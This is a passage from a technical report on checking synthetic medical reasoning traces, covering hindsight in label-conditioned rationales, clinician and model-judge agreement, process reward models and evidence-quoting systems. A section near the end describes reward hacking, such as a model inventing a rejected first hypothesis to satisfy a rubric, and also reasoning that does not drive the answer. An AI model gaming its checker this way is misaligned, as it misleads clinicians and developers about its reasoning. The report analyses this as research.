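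In *Med-Agentic*, Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026) had clinicians check rationales for signs that the writer had known the answer. Med-Agentic diagnoses disease from medical images, such as X-rays and photographs of the retina, so the results may not carry over to patient records. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the training traces ("trajectories"). It received the diagnosis but had to write as if it were examining the patient without knowing the answer. A program rejected text with phrases that revealed it knew, such as "as the label says".

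Two clinicians then checked 200 trajectories. They judged 186 (93%) to be "faithful and forward-looking", 11 to be borderline and 3 to show hindsight. By "faithful", Zhou and colleagues mean that the reasoning could plausibly have come before the diagnosis. But Gemini already had the diagnosis when it wrote its trajectories, so the 93% measures how well the text conceals that fact.

The researchers removed the three trajectories with hindsight and others for neighbouring images, 168 in all. But three out of 200 is 1.5%, and at that rate about 2,700 of the 179,480 trajectories they report for this stage of training would have the same fault. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. (The 179,480 may count calls to Gemini, which made two for each trajectory, and then both the total and the estimate of 2,700 would be half as large.) Removing the faults found in a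 sample leaves most of the others in place, so reviewers would do better to use the faults they find to correct the instructions and have the model write the collection again.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of hindsight with an experiment, which is more informative than reading the traces. They had new traces written for the same images without giving the writer the diagnosis or any other information about the disease, and trained another copy of the model on them. This copy was 67.2% accurate on familiar kinds of images and 52.9% on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 69.7% and 56.5% for the model trained on traces written with hindsight.

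Label-conditioned rationales thus improved accuracy here but lowered ROC-AUC in the studies of dementia and intensive-care deaths. One plausible reason is that a writer who knows the diagnosis knows which part of an image to describe, and the evidence is usually visible there. A record from years before a dementia diagnosis may contain no comparable evidence. The studies also used different measures.

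To test whether the trained model's answers depended on its written observations, the researchers edited the observations and had the model answer again. Deleting a relevant observation changed 13.4% of the answers, compared with 4.6% for an irrelevant one of similar length. Replacing an observation with a contradictory one changed 22.8%. The observations therefore had some influence on the answers. The two clinicians could not have established this by reading the text.

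### How far clinicians agree

The reliability of an audit also depends on whether another clinician would have reached the same verdict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines HealthBench, a large benchmark in which physicians judged whether answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between pairs of physicians and between physicians and a model.

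Broad ratings are even less consistent. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians rated 90 answers from three models on qualities such as logical consistency and medical accuracy. The intraclass correlation was only 0.49, even for the average of the five clinicians' scores. By a standard formula, a single clinician's scores would have a reliability of about 0.16, and reaching 0.75 would take about 16 clinicians. The answers may have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank them reliably, but rationales from one model are likely to have the same problem.

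The two clinicians in MamaReason also had difficulty agreeing on one of the faults on their form. Both saw it in 7 of 35 cases, only one saw it in 13, and neither saw it in 15. They agreed in 63% of cases, but two people ticking boxes at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases in which the model failed, so the figure may not apply to an ordinary sample.

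Clinicians agree more on narrow questions. When Zhou and colleagues had two annotators with radiology training decide whether particular visual features were present in an image, kappa averaged 0.81. Zhao and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.81 when individual physicians judged whether a response had identified the right medical evidence, and from 0.48 to 0.69 when they judged whether it had applied that evidence correctly. An auditor would therefore get more reliable answers to "Is this finding in the record?" than to "Is this good reasoning?", but would still need to check how the evidence was applied, because that is a large part of good reasoning.

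### A language model as the reviewer

Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers often have a language model judge the text instead. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice the same problems as clinicians. The judges had to decide whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out something important. One set contained 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy, in which clinicians had marked omissions and how harmful they were. The other contained 1,281 answers from HealthBench.

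The judges were Llama 3.3, a medical version of Llama called OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini. They used a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist. Their ROC-AUC for telling complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Even with the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones.

The judges' reasons often differed from the clinicians' even when the verdicts agreed. Where both called an answer incomplete, the judge fully identified the clinician's concern in 24.6% of cases and partly identified it in 45.2%. In the other 30.2%, their concerns were entirely different. For example, the clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's criticism was that it didn't list warning signs or conditions that make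 lifting unsafe. Both points are reasonable, but if a developer had used the judge to repair the answer, it would still have lacked the clinician's warning.

These results apply only indirectly to synthetic rationales, because the answers were advice to patients and the judges looked only for omissions. Part of the measurement also relied on language models. GPT-5 Mini checked whether the reasons matched, using examples that two of the researchers had labelled, and GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria to determine which HealthBench answers counted as complete. None of the three judges is among the strongest models of 2026.

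Model judges do much better when clinicians have written the criteria. Zhao and colleagues gave an automated grader physicians' criteria and compared its 1,296 decisions with the majority vote of three other physicians. Kappa was 0.86 overall and 0.70 for whether a response had applied the evidence correctly, slightly above the range for individual physicians. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three model judges agreed with an expert on 93% to 95% of 552 criteria, although this figure isn't corrected for chance. A judge with a written criterion only has to check whether the text meets it, whereas DeLucia and colleagues' judges usually had to identify what was missing without one.

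Adding more language models as judges is a poor substitute for comparing their ratings with those of clinicians. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), three language models and two clinical experts rated 330 short case descriptions. The models agreed almost perfectly with one another, even on items where they disagreed sharply with the experts. A developer who saw only the models' scores would have taken this agreement as evidence that the scores were reliable, and missed the error the models shared.

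Correlation can also hide a systematic error. *ClinDEF* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 between model judges' scores and three experts' scores. But a judge that always scored one point higher than the experts would correlate perfectly with them and still let through rationales that they would reject. Checks of individual scores are often small. For *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 reasoning traces, and one of the researchers reviewed a random 50. Even if all 50 scores had been right, as many as 6% of the rest could have been wrong.

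Agha and colleagues will use a model judge for an item only if its agreement with the human examiners reaches a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. Human examiners will keep scoring the remaining items. In the main analysis, no model will score answers from its own model family, because earlier research found that judges can favour their own family by as much as 10 points.

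## Rewarding each reasoning step

Outcome rewards don't detect false steps, such as the claim that the invented patient's D-dimer rules out a clot. Clinicians would catch these errors, but they can't read the tens of thousands of traces a model writes during reinforcement learning. Some developers therefore train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step.

### How a step gets its score

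A PRM receives the case and the reasoning so far, and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. In the version that Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Med-PRM*, the model chooses between a plus and a minus sign after each step. If it gives these signs the weights $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, the score of step i is

$$r_i = \frac{e^{z_i^+}}{e^{z_i^+} + e^{z_i^-}}.$$

To train the model, developers need a label $y_i$ for every step, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. Training reduces the loss

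$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right],$$

which is large when the model gives a high score to a faulty step or a low score to a sound one. An outcome reward model gives the whole trace a single score, so it can't show where an argument went wrong.

The idea comes from mathematics, where people can check a solution line by line. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues studied process and outcome feedback for mathematical word problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then created PRM800K, a dataset of individual steps labelled by people. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Lightman and colleagues with first showing that process reward models clearly outperform outcome reward models on mathematical reasoning. Medical steps are harder to label because the labeller needs medical knowledge and often has no formal rule to apply.

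### Combining the scores

A developer who wants to compare whole traces has to turn several step scores into one number, and the choice of rule can change which trace wins. Suppose a PRM scores this trace for the invented patient:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| She has sudden breathlessness and low oxygen. | 0.95 |
| A clot in the lungs could explain both. | 0.90 |
| Her D-dimer of 1,450 μg/L rules out a clot. | 0.30 |
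| Heart failure is the best remaining explanation. | 0.90 |

A second trace has four steps that each score 0.75. The trace with the false claim has a slightly higher average (0.76 against 0.75), but the second trace has a much higher minimum (0.75 against 0.30). The product of the scores, which would be the chance that every step is correct if the steps were independent, is also higher for the second trace (0.32 against 0.23).

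Averaging lets three good steps make up for a dangerous one. It also rewards padding. If the model added ten obvious statements that each scored 0.95, the average of the first trace would rise to 0.90 even though the false claim remained, while the minimum would stay at 0.30.

Yun and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score for the whole trace, as do the other medical studies in this section that combine step scores. The usual justification is that one wrong step can invalidate a medical conclusion. But if the scorer wrongly gives one correct step a low score, a good trace can get a low score too. The minimum also doesn't distinguish a trace with one bad step from a trace with five.

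### Labels from sampled continuations

Hiring people who can label medical reasoning steps is expensive, so researchers borrowed a cheaper method from mathematics. A model starts from a given step and finishes the reasoning several times. The step's "soft" label is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

This procedure measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In an example from Yun and colleagues, a patient has eye symptoms from Graves' disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid. The trace first correctly connects the symptoms to the thyroid, but later attributes them to overactive nerves and reaches the wrong answer. Continuations from the early steps tend to go wrong in the same way, so those steps receive low labels even though they are correct.

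The opposite error, giving a false step a good label, matters more for the missing rationale problem. Once a trace includes the claim that the invented patient's D-dimer rules out a clot, most continuations will end in a diagnosis of heart failure, so the false step gets an excellent label. Labels from continuations can therefore have the same weakness as outcome rewards, even though they look like judgements of individual steps.

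To reduce this problem, *MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues) used Monte Carlo tree search to have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explore many lines of reasoning on about 8,000 examples from 16 medical datasets. At each new step, the model gave several quick answers, from 15 for the first step in a trace down to three for later ones. The share of correct answers became the step's value, v, which the search updated as it explored later steps.

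A hard label would count a step as correct whenever v was above zero. On a question with five options, though, a model that guesses at random has a 49% chance of being right at least once in three attempts, and a 96% chance in 15. The researchers therefore also looked at the steps before and after. If a step has a lower value than the one before it, its label is

$$y_i = \left\lceil v_i - \max(0,\; v_{i-1} - v_{i+1}) \right\rceil,$$

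where the brackets mean rounding up. Otherwise they simply round v up. Suppose the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The adjusted value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the step counts as wrong. If the next step had brought the value back up to 0.7, the adjusted value would have been 0.3 and the step would have counted as correct. The rule therefore forgives a wrong turn that the model soon corrects.

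But the rule penalizes only steps that make the right answer less likely. If the false claim about the D-dimer raised the value from 0.6 to 0.8 by removing the main alternative to heart failure, its label would still be 1.

The method helped the model answer questions more accurately. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 59.0% for the original model to 68.4% after training on its own successful traces. It reached 73.1% when the PRM chose the best of 32 traces for each question, compared with 70.0% for a PRM trained on ordinary hard labels. This is good evidence that the adjusted labels were more useful for picking answers, but weaker evidence that the PRM recognized medical errors, because GPT-4o rather than clinicians rated the quality of the reasoning.

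### Checking steps against medical documents

Yun and colleagues had a large language model judge the steps directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 traces per question, and a search program retrieved related passages from guidelines and medical literature. The judge read the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace, then marked each step right or wrong. The researchers trained a smaller PRM on these marks. When scoring a new trace, the PRM also receives retrieved passages, but not the correct answer.

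One example in the paper is a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. After four sound steps, the trace wrongly lists a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract as a possible cause. Such a blockage leads to too little fluid. A PRM trained on continuation labels gave the false step a fairly high score. Med-PRM had a passage with the correct effect, and its scores dropped sharply from the false step onwards.

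Medical experts marked 180 steps from six questions, three easy and three hard, to test the labels. The table shows how well each kind of label correlated with the experts' marks.

| Source of the label | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share of continuations that were correct | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| At least one correct continuation | 0.70 | 0.31 |

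On hard questions, few continuations reach the right answer, so it makes sense that labels based on them do badly. Six questions are far too few to show how large the difference is. The judge could also see the correct answer, which creates the same hindsight problem as label-conditioned rationales. It may have approved a weak step because that step led to the correct answer.

Med-PRM improved accuracy on exam questions, but much of the published gain comes from sampling many answers. Meerkat-8B, a small medical model, answered 66.7% of MedQA questions correctly with one trace per question. A majority vote over 64 traces raised this to 76.0%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 80.4%. The unweighted vote accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

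### Rules and rubrics

For some medical tasks, an ordinary program can check the steps. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies. Reviewers do this before they combine the results of several studies. Guidelines for this task set out criteria and a decision path from those criteria to a rating. For instance, a reviewer might have to record whether the staff who enrolled patients could predict each patient's treatment, because staff who could predict it might have steered sicker patients into one group.

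Because the path is fixed, the program can check the model's intermediate decisions without using another language model to judge them. The researchers report F1 scores up to 20% higher than the best existing models and 6.5% higher than when rewarding only the outcome. They also found that the models' intermediate decisions agreed much more closely with their final ratings.

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and a developer can read it. It could easily catch the false claim about the invented patient, because 1,450 is above the standard D-dimer cut-off of 500. But nobody has a complete set of rules for working out why a 68-year-old is breathless. A rule also can't correct a mistaken input. If the model misreads how a study assigned its patients, it can follow the rest of the decision path correctly and still reach the wrong rating.

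Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, used a rubric as a middle way between fixed rules and a judge's general impression. They developed it with clinicians from evidence-based medicine, the practice of making decisions using the best available research. The rubric covers five activities: asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging its quality, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. They started with 26 yes-or-no criteria and tested them on 300 traces. They then merged overlapping criteria and removed those that nearly all traces passed or nearly all failed, which left 15.

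The FaithMed model can search medical texts before it answers. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each step only on the criteria that apply to it, so a search isn't graded on the final decision. The method then compares the step with others that the model wrote after reading similar evidence. The total advantage of step k in trace j is

$$A_{j,k} = A_j^{\text{outcome}} + 0.05\, A_{j,k}^{\text{process}}.$$

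The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer, and the second is specific to the step.

One of the published cases shows the kind of reasoning this should encourage. A 12-year-old has four numb skin patches caused by leprosy. The standard treatment is two drugs, with a third added for six or more patches. The FaithMed model applied this rule and chose two drugs. An untrained model with the same search tool chose three, on the grounds that the exact number of patches didn't matter.

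The researchers trained two small versions of Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (search only) | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and rubric, one score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and rubric, separate scores per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

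The average gain over outcome-only training is 5.8 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 10.8, but its results don't support that figure. The last two rows are a more informative comparison because both use the rubric. Spreading one score over a whole trace hardly helped, since a good early search could lose credit because of a poor final decision. In the larger model, more than half of the gain over outcome-only training came from a single benchmark of medical calculations, and accuracy fell on one of the other six.

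The four methods would probably treat the false sentence about the D-dimer quite differently:

| Source of the label | Likely verdict on "Her D-dimer of 1,450 μg/L rules out a clot" |
|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | Correct, because the continuations reach heart failure |
| Judge with documents | Wrong, if the search finds a passage on interpreting D-dimer |
| Fixed rule | Wrong, if someone has written a rule for D-dimer |
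| FaithMed's rubric | Wrong, if the sentence cites a passage that contradicts it |

FaithMed's criterion for accurate use of evidence checks only claims that cite a passage, so it might not apply if the sentence had no citation. The sentence would earn no credit on the criteria that call for citations, but the judge might not mark it as false.

### How well checkers find medical errors

Zheng and colleagues planted errors in medical reasoning to measure how well a model can find faulty steps. They collected questions from seven existing sources, some with expert explanations and some with reasoning traces written by language models. Three language models then rewrote the traces to include particular kinds of error, and a program confirmed which steps had changed. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a sound trace and a corrupted one, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. Corrupted traces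 average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

In one of them, the patient has an ovarian tumour called an immature teratoma. The fifth step of the trace contains a made-up blood test result, and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct.

The researchers defined and planted 14 types of error. Six are in the table below. The other eight are repeated steps, circular arguments, contradictions, invented findings, overconfident claims, reversed causes or sequences of events, reasoning that ignores the patient's circumstances, and lists of possible diagnoses that are too short.

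Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the traces, and a second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6% of the records. In a separate test on 1,000 traces, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. But the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped the 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote, about 11% of the total. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases in which physicians and models disagreed, and automated checkers may be least reliable on those cases.

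Most of the tested models judged the steps by following a prompt. Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B as a PRM on 6,870 similar questions. The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing sound ones. The table gives results on the corrupted traces.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
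| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

Of these models, QwQ-32B caught the most errors, but it did so by rejecting nearly every step. Med-PRM rejected steps less often, but still rejected three out of five sound ones. Under the minimum rule, such a checker would give many good traces low scores. GPT-5.4 had the best PRMScore of the models without special training, but it still rejected about a quarter of the sound steps. If 5% of the steps in ordinary traces were wrong and its error rates stayed the same, about six out of seven of the steps it rejected would be sound.

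The rates may vary, however. The trained checker raised a false alarm on only 2% of the traces that had no errors, far fewer than its results on corrupted traces would suggest. Its false alarms seem to cluster around real errors, where they do less harm because the trace deserves a low score anyway.

The trained checker was much better at finding some errors than others. The examples here are invented.

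| Planted error | Example for the invented patient | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "Her D-dimer was 145 μg/L." | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | "Only heart failure can cause this." | 96.8% |
| Added distraction | "At her age, weak bones could explain the breathlessness." | 95.5% |
| Removed safety check | Recommends furosemide without considering her kidneys | 68.8% |
| Replaced medical fact | "NT-proBNP falls when the heart is under strain." | 67.2% |
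| Deleted necessary step | Diagnoses heart failure without mentioning the scan | 53.4% |

Missing safety checks and missing steps are hard to catch because the rationale may contain no false sentence. This is a serious problem for synthetic rationales. The label-conditioned rationale for the invented patient, for example, contained nothing false but left out the possible clot. Training on more examples of such omissions can help. When Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, keeping the traces with missing safety checks raised the detection rate for those omissions by 20 percentage points, though the false alarm rate on error-free traces also rose by 1.6 points.

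The trained checker also found 81% of the wrong steps in traces based on experts' explanations, but only 69% in traces based on text from language models. Developers who want to filter synthetic rationales would be working with the second kind, where the checker missed more errors.

Checkers for mathematics are a poor substitute. The best one that Zheng and colleagues tested caught only 31.7% of the medical errors.

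The study provides some of the evidence on expert review that SafeMed-R1's developers did not collect. Physicians' corrections to the checker's training data raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 70.1% to 76.7% and reduced false alarms on error-free traces from 5.6% to 2.1%. Part of this improvement may come from the checker learning the reviewers' habits, because the same process produced the test labels.

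All the errors in the benchmark are artificial, and the questions come mostly from exams, not patient records. A model that invents a blood test unprompted may do so more subtly than one told to corrupt a trace. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing checkers on errors that models make naturally.

### Using a checker to choose an answer

A checker that is good at finding errors isn't necessarily good at choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues and Yun and colleagues each had Meerkat-8B write 64 traces for every MedQA question, then used their own checker to pick an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

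| Checker | Simple majority vote | Vote weighted by score | Single trace with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 76.0 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 75.8 | 76.0 | 70.1 |

Med-PRM was much worse than the other checker at recognizing sound steps but much better at picking answers. One plausible reason is that its training labels came from a judge that knew the correct answer, so its scores may partly predict whether the final answer is right. The other checker learned from planted errors, which often leave the answer unchanged. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differed in other ways. But a developer who evaluates checkers only by exam accuracy could easily choose the one that is worse at judging reasoning.

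Researchers also disagree about whether to use the single best trace or a weighted vote. Jiang and colleagues found the single best trace more accurate in their MedS3 experiments, but when Yun and colleagues tested MedS3 on their own set of benchmarks, the weighted vote did better (71.1% against 69.5%).

### Training on the checker's choice

A checker can also guide further training when nobody knows the correct answers. In a method called test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each new question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. This reinforces any mistake that the model makes consistently. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, replaced the simple vote with one weighted by Med-PRM. They score each trace by its worst step, S, and convert this score into a weight

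$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(S - \beta)}},$$

where β is the score that gets a weight of one half and α controls how quickly the weight rises around it.

Suppose a model writes five traces about the invented patient. Three end in "pulmonary embolism" and have weights of 0.2 each, while two end in "heart failure" and have weights of 0.8 and 0.7. Pulmonary embolism would win a simple vote, but heart failure wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.6. The model then gets a reward of 1 for each trace that ends in heart failure and 0 for the others.

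The step scores only help to choose the answer. After that, the reward depends on the answer alone, although Fan and colleagues describe the method as replacing the vote with step-wise rewards. A sixth trace that reached heart failure by misreading the D-dimer would have had very little weight in the vote but would still have received the full reward.

When Med-PRM picked the best trace from the trained model, accuracy on MedQA was 73.0%. It was 71.4% when Med-PRM picked from the original model's traces, and 69.8% for a model trained with the simple vote. These percentages fit a sample of 126 questions, so the lead over Med-PRM alone would be two questions. On DDXPlus, a set of diagnosis questions, the lead was larger (83% against 79%). On the medical questions from the MMLU benchmark, the same setup did slightly worse than training with the simple vote.

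### A checker that looks things up

Med-PRM's checker receives one batch of documents before it starts. If a step in the trace concerns a drug that those documents don't cover, the checker has to rely on what it learned in training. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a verifier that can search while it works. It reads part of the trace, writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It then gives a verdict on the whole trace with a written explanation.

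For example, Med-TIV could check the claim about the invented patient by searching for how doctors interpret a raised D-dimer. A clinician could read the explanation and see which source it relied on, which isn't possible with a score of 0.30 alone.

The verifier greatly improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. The model answered 61.0% of MedQA questions correctly with one trace per question and 66.4% with a majority vote over 32 traces. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when the vote excluded traces that Med-TIV had rejected. Med-TIV scored higher with four traces (72.1%) than Med-PRM did with 32 (70.0%).

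The search tool accounts for little of this improvement. In a separate comparison, a version of the verifier trained without it raised accuracy to 69.6%, and adding the tool raised it to 70.5%. The tool also added about one percentage point with another model.

The training labels are a more important limitation. Med-TIV was trained on Med-PRM's data without the step labels, to show that the verifier could learn without them. It learned only from whether each whole trace counted as correct. The Med-TIV paper calls these labels human-annotated, but they probably just record whether the final answer was right. If so, a trace that misread the D-dimer but correctly concluded heart failure would have trained the verifier to approve such reasoning. The verifier would then be judging outcomes, even though it can consult medical literature, and its explanations could have the same faults as the rationales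 it is supposed to check.

### Learning to please the checker

A checker's mistakes matter more when a developer relies on it more heavily. Suppose that one trace in 100 is unsound but receives a nearly perfect score. A single trace will rarely have this problem, but a set of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one such trace, and a rule that picks the highest score will tend to choose it. Fan and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly when Med-PRM chose from a very large number of traces, and they suspect that errors in its scores were the cause. Weighted voting partly addresses this problem, because one overrated trace can't easily outvote the rest.

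Reinforcement learning adds to the danger because the model can learn to produce what the checker scores highly, which is called reward hacking. Pronesti and colleagues list reward hacking, opacity and bias as weaknesses of language models as judges, and they propose fixed rules to address them.

One criterion in FaithMed's rubric rewards visible self-correction. The model passes if it names a first idea, cites the evidence against it and moves to a better one. A model could learn to make up a first idea just to reject it. For the invented patient, it might write, "I first thought of asthma, but the NT-proBNP points to the heart," without having considered asthma, and a reader would think it had reasoned carefully.

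As precautions, FaithMed gave the rubric a small weight relative to the reward for the correct answer and scored each criterion relative to similar steps, so a model gains nothing from passing a criterion that every trace passes. But FaithMed concedes that models may learn to satisfy the rubric while still making unsupported claims. The trained models' higher rubric scores can't rule this out, because the same rubric both rewarded the models and measured their improvement. Clinicians could test for it by reviewing new traces with criteria not used in training.

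### Sound steps that do not drive the answer

Even a perfect checker could approve reasoning that played no part in producing the model's answer. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, damaging the reasoning traces barely changed most models' accuracy. If a model reaches a diagnosis of heart failure from the NT-proBNP alone, step rewards could train it to write an excellent argument about the scan without using the scan to reach its diagnosis. In FaithMed's title, "faithful" means that evidence supports the reasoning, not that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

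Step rewards also made FaithMed's models more accurate, which would be surprising if the steps had no effect on the answers. This is the best argument that the steps matter. It is strongest for searches, because a better query changes what the model reads before it answers, and weaker for comments on the evidence, since the final answer might have been the same without them.

Researchers could test whether step rewards make a model's answer depend more on its reasoning by training one copy of a model with step rewards and another with outcome rewards only. They would then change a key step in each copy's traces, such as from "the scan found no clot" to "the scan found a large clot", and have the models continue from there. If step rewards have this effect, the first copy should change its answer more often. For narrow tasks with fixed rules, a developer could have a program calculate the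 final answer from the model's intermediate decisions, which would ensure that the answer depends on them.

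## Checking reasoning against the patient's record

Developers can also check a rationale against the record it is supposed to explain. One way is to require each step to cite an entry the model could have seen at the time. Another is to hide the later part of the record and use it to test reasoning based on the earlier part. Both methods need far less of clinicians' time than an audit, and an ordinary program can do some of the checking.

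Suppose a model has to assess the invented patient before her CT scan. The program could check that each cited entry exists, that it contains the quoted words and that it was recorded before the assessment. "D-dimer 1,450 μg/L" passes all three checks. "She had gained weight" fails because no entry mentions it. "CT: no clot" is an exact quotation from her record but fails because nobody had done the scan yet.

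### How EviGen builds an explanation from quotations

In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts an outcome and supports the prediction with exact quotations. They tested it on predicting deaths within a year of leaving hospital, using discharge notes and diagnosis codes from MIMIC-IV. They also tested it on predicting later diagnoses of autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), using records of children's visits up to the ages of 18 months and three years. The children's records average more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), too long for a clinician to reread for every prediction.

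EviGen starts with a predictor that searches the patient's record for useful evidence. The predictor has 8 or 12 search patterns that start out random, and training adjusts them until the passages they find help to predict the recorded outcome, whereas an ordinary search looks for text that resembles a question. For each patient, the predictor uses only the patterns that suit the record, and each pattern retrieves up to four passages or codes. The predictor uses this evidence to calculate a probability, then estimates how much each passage or code raised or lowered it.

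A language model receives the probability and the five most influential passages. For each passage, it writes a summary, an exact quotation with a reference to the source, and an explanation of why the finding matters. A program then compares every quotation with the source and flags any mismatch. In one published example, the predictor gives a boy an 84% chance of ADHD. The rationale quotes one note that his father, brother and sister have ADHD and another that he was born at 32 weeks.

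The predictor used these passages, so the rationale is more closely connected to the prediction than one a model writes freely. But the language model supplies the explanations, and the predictor may have relied on a passage for a different reason than the one given. A note about premature birth might predict an ADHD diagnosis partly because premature children see more specialists and so have more chances to be diagnosed.

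### Results for prediction and quotation

EviGen had a higher ROC-AUC on all three tasks than every language model in the study that had not been fine-tuned. The fairer comparison is with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same outcome labels. One version of it read up to 32,000 tokens of the most recent record, and another read passages that an ordinary search found.

| Method | Death within a year | Autism | ADHD |
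|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained language model | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
| Fine-tuned on recent record | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Fine-tuned on search results | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.647 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than EviGen on deaths, where records average only 14,000 tokens and usually fit within the limit. EviGen did clearly better on the long childhood records. Selecting evidence therefore seems most useful when a model can't read the whole record.

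Li and colleagues also measured "faithfulness", which is closer to what this report calls record grounding. Each rationale had to pass 22 checks. A program checked the five references and five quotations, and GPT-4o checked whether the explanations followed from the quotations and added no new facts. When Llama-3.1-8B explained predictions of death, 6.1% of its rationales passed every check if it was given the full record, 13.7% if it was given search results and 58.8% if it was given EviGen's evidence. Across four language models and three tasks, EviGen had the highest pass rate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

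EviGen's own pass rates ranged from 26.7% to 68.3%, so even in the best case nearly a third of its rationales failed at least one check. The standard is strict, since a rationale with a 98% chance of passing each of 22 independent checks would pass all of them only 64% of the time. Still, the language model often misquoted passages it had just received. In the Llama example, about 27% of the rationales had at least one faulty quotation or reference.

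### A real quotation with a wrong inference

String matching can't detect a medical error. In "Her D-dimer was 1,450 μg/L, which rules out a lung clot", the value can match the record exactly, but a D-dimer that high doesn't rule out a clot. The ADHD example has a milder error of the same kind. The rationale correctly quotes the boy's birth at 32 weeks but calls it "very preterm", which it defines as under 34 weeks. The World Health Organization uses the term for births before 32 weeks.

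A quotation can also be exact but out of date if staff copied the line forward from an earlier note. A rationale can quote only the evidence for one side. An argument for heart failure that cites the invented patient's NT-proBNP and low oxygen but omits her D-dimer could pass all 22 checks.

EviGen therefore has a checker, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that scores each step and flags doubtful ones for a clinician. To create its training data, GPT-4o-mini corrupted three to seven steps of a rationale at a time. It added unsupported claims, altered numbers or other details, replaced specific statements with vague ones, changed the influence scores or moved a reference to the wrong document. None of these corruptions drew a false medical conclusion from a correct quotation, so the checker had no planted examples of the D-dimer mistake.

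The checker distinguished corrupted steps from the originals with a ROC-AUC of 0.978, but it was much less useful on rationales that a model had written without deliberate errors. For each of 300 patients, Li and colleagues had a larger Llama model write ten rationales, which the checker ranked and GPT-4o judged for consistent reasoning. The rationales ranked last passed 42.3% of the time, compared with an average of 54.1% for the rest, but even those ranked first passed only 56.7%.

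One likely reason is that training treated every uncorrupted step as correct, even though a language model had also written those steps. If the ADHD example had been in the training data, the checker would have learned to accept its definition of "very preterm". Li and colleagues describe the checker as a preliminary screening tool and do not claim that its flags help clinicians find errors.

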